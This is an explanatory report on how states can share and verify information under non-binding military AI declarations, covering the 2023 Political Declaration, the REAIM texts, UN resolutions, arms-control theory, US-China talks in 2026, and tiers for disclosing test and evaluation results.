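# Information-sharing and verification under military AI political declarations

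## Military AI declarations and what they ask states to share

Military AI declarations are public texts in which governments set out how they intend to develop and use artificial intelligence in their armed forces. The systems range from software that picks out vehicles in drone footage or helps a staff officer order spare parts to weapons that can select a target without further human input. The most important texts are the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in February 2023 and issued in its current version that November, and those from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits took place in The Hague in 2023, in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The UN General Assembly has also taken up the subject every year since 2024.

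These declarations encourage states to test their military AI and to share some information about how they govern it. None of them requires states to share test results or makes anyone responsible for checking what states report. Defence and foreign ministry officials who want to build a working exchange of information have to start from this wording and work out how much sharing it can support.

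### Endorsing a declaration and joining a treaty

A political declaration is a text that states endorse publicly but creates no legal obligation. In February 2023, the State Department described its own declaration as "a series of non-legally binding guidelines describing best practices", as quoted by the trade outlet MeriTalk.

To become a party to a treaty, a government normally signs it, obtains whatever approval the constitution requires (often a parliamentary vote) and deposits a formal instrument of ratification. Endorsing a declaration usually only requires a ministry to tell the organisers that they may add the country's name to the list. Many treaties also have a withdrawal clause with a notice period. The Political Declaration has no such clause because it is not legally binding.

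If a party breaks a treaty, the other parties can invoke its legal responsibility, demand that it stop and in some cases take it to court. A state that ignores a declaration it has endorsed risks embarrassment and some loss of trust among its partners, which may be serious or trivial depending on who notices. Drafters signal this difference through their verbs. Treaties use "shall", while the Political Declaration uses "should" for practical measures and "will" for follow-up promises, and never uses "shall". It uses "must" only in the opening paragraph, to restate duties that states already have under international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Those duties apply whether or not a state has endorsed anything about AI.

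### Terms from engineering and from arms control

Testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) is the engineering work of finding out whether a system does what it should. Suppose an army buys software that marks vehicles in drone video. Engineers run it on 10,000 labelled images and it finds 94% of the vehicles. A foreign partner can learn very little from that figure alone. The partner would want to know that all the images showed open desert at midday, how the engineers scored a half-hidden truck, how often the software marked a vehicle where there was none, and which version they tested. Without the test conditions, nobody can judge whether the 94% figure is relevant to a snowy forest. An evaluation result is therefore the measured outcome together with the conditions under which the testers obtained it.

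In red-teaming, testers act as opponents and deliberately look for ways to make a system fail. A red team testing the same software might try netting, painted patterns or doctored video until a truck disappears from the screen. The team's written findings help the developer, but they are also instructions for beating the system. An incident report describes an unintended failure or near failure that happened in training or use.

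Confidence-building measures, a term from diplomacy, are voluntary steps, such as a notification or a visit, that reduce uncertainty between states about each other's forces. The standard example is advance notice of a large military exercise, so that a neighbour does not have to guess why armoured columns are moving towards the border. Such a measure can help even if nobody checks the notice, though it helps more if the neighbour may also send observers.

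Engineers use "verification" to mean confirming that a product meets its specification, which the developer usually does. Arms control negotiators use it to mean that outsiders check whether a state's statement about its conduct is true, as when inspectors visit a base and count missiles against a declared number. A targeting system could pass every engineering check and other governments might still have no way of knowing that it had. Below, "verification" has the negotiators' meaning, and "TEVV" covers the engineers'.

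### The Political Declaration of November 2023

By mid-November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the Political Declaration, according to Vergun's US Defense Department news article, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. The two-page text consists of an opening paragraph, ten measures lettered A to J, six promises about follow-up, and a closing paragraph on definitions. The table summarizes the measures. Its last column lists the documents that a ministry would probably have on file if it had carried out each measure, and so could in principle share. These entries are inferred from the declaration's wording.

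| Measure | What endorsing states should do | Records this would probably leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Have their military organisations adopt and implement the principles | A policy or directive |
| B | Take steps, such as legal reviews, so that use fits their obligations; consider how AI could better protect civilians | A review procedure; the reviews themselves |
| C | Have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications | The name of the responsible office; the threshold at which it steps in |
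| D | Minimise unintended bias | Methods and results of bias tests |
| E | Ensure that personnel exercise appropriate care | General instructions, little else |
| F | Use methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that their own defence personnel can audit | Technical documentation; audit reports |
| G | Train the people who use or approve the systems, including against automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) | Course outlines; training records |
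| H | Give each capability explicit, well-defined uses | Statements of intended use |
| I | Test safety, security and effectiveness within those uses and across the whole life cycle; monitor systems that keep learning | Test plans; evaluation results; monitoring data |
| J | Build in safeguards, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system | Safeguard designs; incident reports |

Under Measure I, a state should test a system "within" the well-defined uses described in Measure H. If states exchanged test results without also stating what each system is for, the results would be hard to interpret. Measure I also says that testing should be "appropriate and rigorous", but each state decides for itself what meets that standard.

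Measure F is the only one of the ten that uses the word "transparent". Its wording, "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel", covers a state's own staff and does not commit states to openness with each other. Measure F still helps an exchange indirectly, because a ministry can only share documentation it has kept.

Anything about sharing has to come from the six follow-up promises. Endorsing states will:

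- implement the measures;
- make their commitment public and "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures";
- support other appropriate efforts towards responsible and lawful use;
- "pursue continued discussions among the endorsing States" on how they develop, deploy and use military AI;
- promote effective implementation, and "refine these measures or establish additional measures that the endorsing States find appropriate";
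- engage the rest of the international community, including in other forums.

The second promise is the closest the Political Declaration comes to a reporting commitment, but it specifies few details. It has no template, so one state may publish a forty-page strategy and another a press release. It sets no deadline or interval for updates. It also names no recipient. The words "make public" and "release" suggest publication to the world at large, and the declaration sets up no secretariat to collect the documents or notice if one was missing. Nobody is assigned to compare what a state releases with what it does.

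States promise to release information about how they implement the measures, not about how well their systems perform. A ministry that publishes its AI directive on its website has released information on its implementation of measure A, and can fairly say it has kept its promise.

The promise can also be read more broadly. Measure I is one of "these measures", so the promise covers an account of how a state tests its systems, and arguably a summary of the results. But the releasing state decides what information is "appropriate". An official can therefore defend an exchange of evaluation results at home as a way of carrying out the Political Declaration, but cannot tell a foreign counterpart that the Declaration requires it.

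The fourth and fifth promises are probably more useful to that official than the second. Continued discussions give endorsing states a reason to meet, and they have used it for expert-level exchanges and capacity-building, according to UN Web TV's notice for a side event, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The power to "establish additional measures" also lets a group of endorsing states agree on a reporting template, a calendar and a contact list without reopening the text.

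Another weakness is the declaration's definition of "artificial intelligence". The closing paragraph acknowledges that people interpret the term in various ways, then defines it very broadly as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. This covers both a translation tool and a loitering munition, so two states could each report in good faith on "military AI capabilities" and mean entirely different parts of their inventories. Anyone who designs an information exchange will have to define its scope separately.

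### The REAIM texts

The 2023 Hague summit produced a Call to Action, and the 2024 Seoul summit produced a Blueprint for Action. Both are non-binding statements of principle. At the 2026 A Coruña summit, REAIM participants declared in the *Pathways to Action* that the time had come for "operationalization of the principles" in the two earlier documents.

The *Pathways* are meant for a wider audience than the Political Declaration. States lead REAIM, but companies, universities and civil society groups take part, and the recommendations are an invitation to "all stakeholders, as applicable". The *Pathways* are also longer, with 28 numbered paragraphs, and more concrete in places. Four of these paragraphs directly concern information exchange.

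Paragraph 15 explicitly covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Under it, states should promote TEVV and write requirements for it into policy, doctrine and procurement. TEVV should include qualification or certification "where appropriate", against requirements proportionate to the expected benefits and risks. Each system should also have defined use cases for which it has been tested and validated. This goes a little further than measures H and I of the Political Declaration. If a state followed it, every fielded system would have a record linking it to particular uses and tests, which could be used to produce an evaluation result that an outsider could interpret.

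Under paragraph 18, states should keep audit trails and documentation across a system's life cycle, "including mechanisms for incident reporting and lessons learned". The Political Declaration has no equivalent, since its measure J covers safeguards against failure but not the recording of failures. Paragraph 21 encourages each state to designate a national focal point within the relevant departments, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer, and lists international cooperation among the purposes of the post. This may be the document's most practical provision for someone building an information exchange, because the first obstacle is often finding out whom to contact.

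All three of these paragraphs, however, stand under a heading about the national level. The incident reports of paragraph 18 travel up a state's own chain of command, and no sentence in the document sends them abroad. Sharing between states belongs to a separate heading, where paragraph 23 invites participants to undertake confidence-building measures "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate". It offers four sorts of activity:

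- sharing appropriate information on national policies, principles, governance structures and oversight arrangements, together with frameworks and methods for legal reviews and for risk assessment, where consistent with national security;
- outreach and regional cooperation, including seminars, table-top exercises (in which officials talk through an imagined crisis) and "the exchange of lessons learned and good practices";
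- looking into visits to facilities and centres of excellence, or exchanges with them, if these are practicable and national security allows;
- considering crisis-communication arrangements to reduce the risk of unintended escalation.

The first item is the most detailed list of shareable information in any of these texts, and everything on it describes how a state governs its AI. A state that shared all of it would tell its partners who approves a system, what lawyers examine and how officials grade risk, but not how any system had performed in a test. The list omits evaluation results, red-team findings, incident reports and TEVV methods. The omission of TEVV methods is odd because the list includes methods for legal review and risk assessment, and paragraph 15 treats TEVV as a routine part of procurement.

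The *Pathways* do not make clear whether test information was left out on purpose. The qualifiers "appropriate", "voluntary" and "consistent with national security", all in one paragraph, suggest caution, and paragraph 17 recommends stronger protection for the confidentiality of data. But the word "including" introduces the four items, so the list is open. Lessons learned from a failed trial would fit the second item, and a visit to a test centre would fit the third. A proposal to share test information would go beyond what the *Pathways* recommend but would not contradict them.

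Paragraph 11 warns that fast advances in capability "may outpace assurance methods", and it mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence among the advances to anticipate. (Assurance is the work of building justified confidence that a system is reliable and secure.) Information that states share could therefore become outdated, since a result from last year's version of a system, obtained with last year's methods, may be a poor guide to the version now in the field. The *Pathways* recommend that states update their risk assessments regularly, but not that they update information they have already shared.

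### Who has endorsed the texts, and the votes at the UN

Support for the REAIM documents has shrunk as they have become more specific. More than 60 states endorsed the Seoul text of 2024. At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed the new declaration, as the news summary site Particle News reported in February 2026, and the United States and China both declined. By early July, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 states, including most of NATO's European members, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Ukraine, Singapore, Kenya and Pakistan. The United States and China were still absent, as were Russia, India and Israel. France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on the list.

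Far more states have voted to discuss the subject. In November 2024 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, approved a draft resolution on AI in the military domain. The vote was 165 to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against. The draft, which became resolution 79/239, encouraged states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI at all levels, and listed an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks.

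A year later the follow-up draft passed the First Committee by 163 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as the states against. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/58 by 167 to 5, again with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) dates the resolution to 1 December 2025 and says the Assembly decided to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, where states would share views on a report by the Secretary-General, on proposals for norms and on next steps. UNODA would then send a factual summary to the First Committee. Like nearly all General Assembly resolutions addressed to states, the resolution is a non-binding recommendation, and no state has to bring any particular information to the exchanges.

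At the same sitting, the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, demanding that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems. The vote was much more divided, at 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions. France and the United Kingdom, which later endorsed the *Pathways*, voted against the resolution along with the United States and Russia. The contrast is a reason for caution about the large majorities, since states that readily vote for an exchange of views may object when a text covers a specific system they own.

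In autumn 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee backed a resolution on military AI for the third year running, keeping the subject on the Assembly's agenda. South Korea and the Netherlands had again put the text forward, as the Korean Culture and Information Service reported in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The two governments also hosted the first REAIM summits.

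Newcomers often confuse the declarations with the separate resolutions and negotiations on autonomous weapons. Those negotiations concern possible rules for one class of weapons, while the declarations cover all military AI and leave the choice of weapons to each state. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, reports a majority of similar size for a resolution on these weapons. The negotiations, however, ended in November 2026 with only an agreement to keep talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

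### Whether the United States still stands by its own declaration

The United States, which wrote the Political Declaration, has moved away from nearly every other text on this subject. It endorsed the Seoul document in 2024 and voted for the UN resolution that autumn, but voted against the next resolution in November 2025. Klare (2025) described this reversal in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, written for the Arms Control Association. The United States declined to endorse the *Pathways* in February 2026 and, as Klare (2026) noted, stayed away from the Geneva exchange in June.

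None of these acts concerns the Political Declaration itself, and they do not settle whether the United States still regards it as policy. In its explanation of the 2025 vote, which Reaching Critical Will quotes, the United States objected to "creating a global governance regime" for AI through the UN. A government could hold that view and still honor the Political Declaration, which has no institution behind it and which the United States drafted outside the UN. The US record, including its absence in Geneva, is harder to reconcile with the sixth follow-up promise, in which endorsing states said they would engage the rest of the international community "including in other fora".

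The American position is therefore uncertain, and it is hard to resolve from outside because a state can stop honouring the declaration without withdrawing its endorsement. A name on the 2023 list is evidence only of what that government thought in 2023. An official who hopes to include the United States in an exchange would do better to ask for a named contact with authority to share information and a recent document on how the Pentagon is carrying out the ten measures. The United States could not easily provide these if its commitment had lapsed.

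## Choosing partners and deciding what the exchange is for

An official has to decide what an exchange is for before asking another government for a contact, because the purpose mostly determines the choice of partners. The declarations and the talks around them mix four purposes: reassuring a rival, fighting alongside an ally, helping a state with little capacity to test, and checking that endorsing states keep their promises.

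### Four purposes and what each one needs

None of the declarations separates these purposes. The entries in the table are inferences from what a recipient would do with the information.

| Purpose | What the recipient needs to know | Detail and timing | Who could see it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reassuring a rival | Which decisions stay with people; whom to call when a system misbehaves | Little technical detail; very fast in an emergency | The rival, often the public too |
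| Fighting alongside an ally | How a particular version performs in the conditions of a joint operation, and how it fails | Full results, renewed with each update | The ally's cleared staff |
| Helping a state with little testing capacity | How to test: methods, training, model contracts, practice data | Practical and reusable; need not concern any fielded system | Any endorsing state |
| Checking that endorsers keep their promises | Whether each state has done what each measure asks | The same questions for everyone, at fixed intervals, with supporting documents | All endorsing states, perhaps the public |

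Suppose a later trial shows that the vehicle-marking software from the desert test misses half of all trucks parked under white netting in snow. An ally about to join the same winter exercise needs that finding and the software's version number this week. A rival could use the finding to hide its trucks. A state with no test range of its own would have no use for the figure, but it could use the images and the scoring rules. Someone checking whether the army kept its promises mainly wants to know whether it ran a winter test before fielding the software and whether anyone acted on the result.

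A single report would serve the four readers poorly. If the rival will read it, the ministry has to delete the line about netting, which is the one line the ally needs. If the ministry restricts the report to allies, it can keep that line but has nothing to give anyone else. A single report also can't meet every deadline, because a warning to a rival about a stray drone has to arrive within minutes, while a yearly report is fast enough for checking promises.

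Helping states and checking on them also conflict, though less obviously. A state that wants help has to admit that its testing is weak, and it will be reluctant to do so in a report that others use to grade it. If an organiser uses one form for both purposes, the states that most need help will probably overstate how good their testing is.

### Why openness between rivals is expensive

The best account of what goes wrong between rivals comes from research on arms control. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why two states rarely negotiate the outcome that an arms race would give them, even though in principle they could do so and save the money. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can remove that fear by allowing inspections.

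Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. In their bargaining model, one state can arm, at a cost and with some chance of success in each period. A second state watches and can respond with war, sanctions or arms of its own. If the arming state accepts monitoring, the watching state is more likely to catch it cheating, but may also do better in a conflict.

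Monitoring under a deal must reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal (the security requirement). If deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe, no deal is possible.

In the model, a deal is always possible when openness exposes nothing else of military value, because the two sides can increase monitoring until it is sufficient, however strong the temptation to cheat. Distrust therefore prevents agreement only if inspection also has harmful side effects.

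In a hypothetical case, two states agree not to field a certain kind of autonomous weapon. A state that cheats gains 3 if it goes undetected and loses 9 if it is caught, counting sanctions and the rival's reaction. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, the average payoff from cheating is 3 × (1 − *p*) − 9 × *p*, or 3 − 12*p*. This is negative only if *p* is above 25%.

Suppose that satellites and spies give each side a 10% chance of catching the other, that yearly visits to test centres would raise this to 30%, and that the deal is worth 2 to each state. If hosting the visits exposes secrets worth 1, each state still comes out ahead by 1 and the deal works. If it exposes secrets worth 4, each state would lose 2 by signing. The deal then fails even if both governments meant to keep it. (The example treats exposure as a flat price. In Coe and Vaynman's model, exposure does its damage by tempting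 the watching state to break the deal.)

The same arithmetic is discouraging for political declarations, because the penalty for ignoring one is mostly embarrassment. If the penalty is 1 instead of 9, the chance of detection has to exceed 75%. But the temptation may also be small, since few governments gain much by skipping tests of their own equipment. With a gain of 0.5 and a penalty of 1, the threshold is about 33%.

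Coe and Vaynman check their argument against three historical cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered capital ships, which governments could monitor through espionage. Most Cold War agreements also covered arms that each superpower could monitor on its own.

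The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. That makes the cases important, but the figure doesn't measure how often the trade-off was decisive, and Coe and Vaynman chose the settings themselves. Iraq is probably their best evidence, because fear of cheating alone cannot explain why a government with no banned weapons left would obstruct the inspectors who could have confirmed this.

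The model does not fit an information exchange exactly, because an exchange limits no weapons. But Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of openness, and they note that readers may infer things a report does not disclose, so any exchange that includes a rival faces some version of the trade-off. The trade-off is much milder between allies because neither expects the other to attack, though leaks remain a worry.

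### Whether software raises or lowers the cost

Software looks like a hard case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. They expect inspections to be more intrusive when a capability is small, quick to produce, deployable at many sites or similar to something civilian, and military AI often has all of these properties. They say warships should be easier to limit without inspections than equally powerful cyber weapons, because a warship is large and nobody mistakes it for something civilian. States also want to curb military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology, a dilemma that *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines. Thoroughly checking the model behind a targeting system might require inspecting a company that sells the same model to hospitals.

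Software is also awkward to inspect because an engineer with enough access to judge a model may be able to copy it or learn how to defeat it. The developer can also replace the software the day after the visit.

Other features make inspection less risky. Coe and Vaynman argue that the severity of the trade-off also depends on which other secrets are near the thing being inspected. An inspector who counts tanks has to go to where they are kept, and also sees the fuel depot. The owner of software could instead run it on a computer in a third country, using images made for the test, so the inspector would never see a base. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to be less risky at sites owned by civilian firms with no security role. Private companies develop much of the AI that armed forces buy, but they have their own trade secrets, so this advantage may be smaller than it seems.

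Software probably makes it harder to show a rival what a system can do, but has much less effect on how hard it is to explain who decides when to use the system. An exchange between rivals therefore has better prospects if it keeps to questions of control, at least until technical means of checking improve.

### Allies and the agreements that let secrets move

Allies can share real test results because many of them have already agreed on how to protect each other's secrets. The usual instrument is a general security agreement, which is normally legally binding. The details vary, but a typical agreement will:

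- match the two countries' markings, so that each knows which of its own grades corresponds to the other's "secret";
- oblige the recipient to protect the material as it would protect its own, and to show it only to people who hold a clearance and need it for their work;
- forbid the recipient to use the material for another purpose, or pass it to a third country, without the sender's consent;
- require the recipient to report any loss or leak.

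Such an agreement removes one good reason for refusing to share information, but it does not oblige a government to send anything. A contractor that owns the test data may also still refuse to let the government pass them on.

Because of the rule on third countries, five countries that rely on bilateral agreements need ten of them to cover every pair, and the 47 states that had endorsed the Political Declaration by November 2023 would need 1,081. NATO members avoid this problem among themselves because they have a common agreement. Even so, if a report draws on classified data from three countries, all three must consent before anyone can show it to an outsider.

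The most recent example of close partners working together on military AI is the joint declaration on AI partnership that Britain and Ukraine signed in Kyiv in August 2026. According to Stanciuc's *The UK and Ukraine have signed a declaration on AI-enabled military capabilities* (2026), which draws on the Ukrainian presidency's account, it covers the development and deployment of AI-enabled military capabilities. The declaration is hard to assess from outside because neither government has published the text or said what funding, if any, supports it.

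Stanciuc describes Britain as the partner most explicitly seeking access to what Ukraine has learned in four years of war. Records from the front could be worth more to the British Army than any laboratory result, because they show how systems fail when an enemy is trying to make them fail. But a declaration of partnership does not by itself allow the two governments to share classified files, and outsiders cannot tell whether this one mentions test results. Both governments have endorsed the *Pathways to Action*, but their exchange may serve both armies well without giving the other endorsing states any information.

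### The wider group of endorsing states

A government can endorse a declaration without showing that it can keep a secret or run a test, so endorsing states differ more than the lists suggest. The A Coruña list includes Canada and Japan as well as Kenya and Pakistan. Some of these states have laboratories and test ranges, while others mainly buy finished systems and rely on the seller's figures, perhaps without the right to inspect the software.

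Trust between states varies for reasons unrelated to AI. Pakistan imports most of its weapons from China, so a Japanese ministry might hesitate to send it a sensitive test report. Pakistan might worry that anything it reported about a Chinese-built system would soon reach the United States.

Tensions between the United States and its European allies had also made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, according to people at A Coruña cited in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves relative to their adversaries.

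A group like this could share test methods, course outlines and policies, and answer a common questionnaire about the Political Declaration's ten measures. It is a poor place to discuss the weaknesses of particular systems, because a single careless recipient could expose the information.

### Rivals: the United States and China in 2026

Neither the United States nor China endorsed the *Pathways*, but they began discussing AI with each other during 2026. Trump and Xi talked about AI guardrails at their May summit but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). By July the two governments were planning a September meeting, which the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described as the first dialogue on AI between the two countries under the Trump administration.

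China's commerce ministry said the United States and China held the September meeting within their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

Xi then visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and both governments put the results in writing. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces the Chinese list. Its seventh item sets up an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, schedules the next exchange for November and announces a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House version beside the Chinese one, and the wording is nearly the same. The American version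 calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, and gives the date of the next exchange as "by" November instead of "in" November. Neither version defines an AI incident.

After its eight items, the Chinese document separately reports that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". That sentence does not mention AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called the Chinese statement "light on details".

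As of 17 November, the next round of the U.S.-China AI dialogue was due but had not yet taken place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its own models was involved in a serious incident. Neither government had said publicly who would receive such an alert or what would happen next (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). From 18 to 20 November, the U.S. and Chinese militaries held their annual maritime safety talks in Shanghai and reviewed how they were applying the rules for encounters at sea and in the air. The Global Times account of the talks does not mention AI (*China, US militaries hold working group meeting*, 2026).

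Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports all three remarks.

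These remarks amount to different rules. A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would break the rule about "any military decisions", but perhaps not the one about major operations. "Involved" is also vague. It could describe an officer who approves every target or one who approved the whole operation a week earlier.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Outsiders mostly have to rely on one American official's television interview for the agreement's wording.

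In September the two governments had put in writing a dialogue, an incident channel and a plan for a military memorandum. None of these provides for sharing test information, which is roughly what one would expect from Coe and Vaynman's argument. A meeting or a telephone line exposes very little, but checking a promise about human involvement would require each government to examine the other's command procedures.

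The Shenzhen understanding may still lead to a firmer agreement. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. States that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. If she is right, a detailed agreement on human control may depend less on negotiation than on a change of leadership in either country. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

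### Starting with allies or starting with rivals

People who would start with allies argue that this is feasible. Allies have secure networks and security agreements, and they share an interest in accurate information because a partner's faulty targeting software could kill their own soldiers. A few governments can work out forms and scoring rules, then offer the others a system that already works.

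Sceptics of arms control have a harsher argument for the same order. They believe a hostile government will not give up a capability it considers critical. They also argue that a democracy that values the negotiating process tends to overlook violations and keeps complying long after the other side has stopped, which weakens its security.

Some people would start with rivals because they think the danger is greatest there. An ally's faulty software can cause a terrible accident, but two nuclear-armed states that misread each other's machines could start a war. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need it. They wrote as the September summit ended with plans for an incident line but no formal AI agreement. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated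 Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", as ABC News reported.

The two camps disagree mainly about which failure to fear more, and they want different information. An official could therefore pursue both aims through separate channels, sending test results to allies and keeping a contact line open to rivals. The difficulty is that one channel might damage the other. An allied exchange that helps its members field AI faster may alarm the states it leaves out. Zelenskyy, for instance, said that Ukraine and Britain would "accelerate development and deployment" of military AI. Allies, in turn, may wonder what a partner tells a rival about systems they share, although the rule on third countries gives them some protection.

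A middle-sized endorsing state with no summit diplomacy of its own has fewer options. It could realistically start with the few partners with which it already has security agreements, and publish a contact point that any government, including a rival, can call.

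## Sharing test and evaluation results

Once a ministry has chosen its partners, it must decide how much of its test record to send them. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government teams that test AI during development, gives the most detailed public account of what such a record contains. The guidebook lists the Political Declaration among the key policies on responsible AI, so the Pentagon still counted it as policy in February 2025, at least formally.

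In December 2024, American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed a list of 22 practices for testing military AI, after nearly two years of unofficial talks. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, summarizes the list. The experts did not speak for their governments, but the list shows what people from rival countries could agree on.

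### What an evaluation produces

Taken together, the two documents suggest that a full evaluation leaves a record of six things:

- The defined use, meaning what the system is for, who will operate it and where. Pentagon policy ties approval of a model and its data to a specific use, so approval for spotting ships does not carry over to trucks.
- The test conditions, which should be as close as possible to those of real operations. The record should also separate live trials from simulated ones.
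- The data. The guidebook recommends a "data card" that gives the source of the data, when and why someone collected them, what the labels mean, every later alteration (including any synthetic images) and any known defects.
- The measures, or the rules that turn the system's answers into a number.
- The results, both typical and worst-case.
- The known limits. Developers can record these on a "model card", which describes what the model is, what it is supposed to do and where it falls short.

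Financial incentives, as well as technical considerations, can shape the choice of measures. The guidebook gives the example of a detector for chemical attacks whose developer earns more for each attack it catches. The developer therefore penalizes missed attacks so heavily in training that the detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable. A partner who saw only the detection rate would think the detector excellent, because that rate doesn't count false alarms.

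Worst-case results need their own tests because a tiny change in the input can reverse the output of many machine-learning models, and no theory predicts where this will happen. Good results at 500 and 1,000 metres therefore don't guarantee a good one at 750. An aircraft's performance is easier to predict because it mostly changes smoothly and engineers know where the exceptions are, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends actively searching for such failures in machine-learning models, and these searches produce the red-team findings discussed in the next section.

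A record also has to show which stage of testing it comes from. The guidebook separates tests of the data, of the model alone, of the whole system containing the model, and of the system after fielding. A model that does well on stored images may do worse when the camera vibrates and the operator is tired. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) cautions that technical measures may not reflect performance in operations.

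Some systems, such as software that suggests courses of action, cannot be scored against a single right answer. Engineers test this software by giving it simulated problems and judging its proposals. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, argues that a simple accuracy score cannot show whether such a system respects proportionality, the rule against excessive harm to civilians. Callahan works for Scale AI, which builds tests of this kind, but the point is still valid. The record for a planning tool would have to include the scenarios and the criteria used to judge its proposals.

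### A ladder of disclosure

A fictional recognition system sorts drone images into "military vehicle" and "anything else". In its main test, it labels 970 of 1,000 images correctly. The army that owns it could tell other governments about this test in five steps, each revealing more than the last. The entries below are inferences from what each kind of record contains.

| What the army shares | Content in this example | What a partner can conclude | What an opponent learns |
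| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | The directive that requires a test before fielding, and the office that approves it | A rule exists; whether anyone follows it remains unknown | Very little |
| Test method | How testers choose and label images, how they score answers, what counts as a pass | Whether a good score would deserve trust; how to run a similar test | Which conditions the testers consider, and perhaps which they overlook |
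| Summary result | "One of our recognition systems scored 97%" | Some testing took place, and the technology works to some degree | A rough level of capability |
| Result for a named system | The version number, with results by season, terrain and range, and known failures | Whether to rely on it in a joint operation, and when not to | When and where to hide from it |
| Raw data or access | The images and the system's answer to each, or the software itself | Everything above, plus the ability to rescore the test or run new ones | Enough to design decoys against it, and what the drone's sensors can see |

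Sharing a named result creates most of the danger because an opponent can act on it, but it is also the first step that gives an ally what it needs for a joint operation. The summary result, the middle step, appeals to press offices because it sounds like evidence, but a partner can do little with it.

The full text of the model practices, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, asks states to consider, where national security allows, releasing documentation standards, design policy and doctrine, legal review procedures and the criteria for how rigorous a test must be. Both American and Chinese experts accepted this, so these steps are probably tolerable even between rivals. Another practice calls for plans to communicate test results to "all relevant stakeholders", but names only military commanders and civilian leaders. None of the practices asks a state to send results abroad.

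Even the lower steps can reveal sensitive information. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that a public call for bids can show adversaries what American systems cannot yet do. A published test method could do the same if, for instance, it announced that trials under snow netting would begin next year. For calls for bids, the guidebook suggests sharing general requirements publicly, more detail at closed meetings and the rest in classified documents. This layered approach would also suit an exchange between governments.

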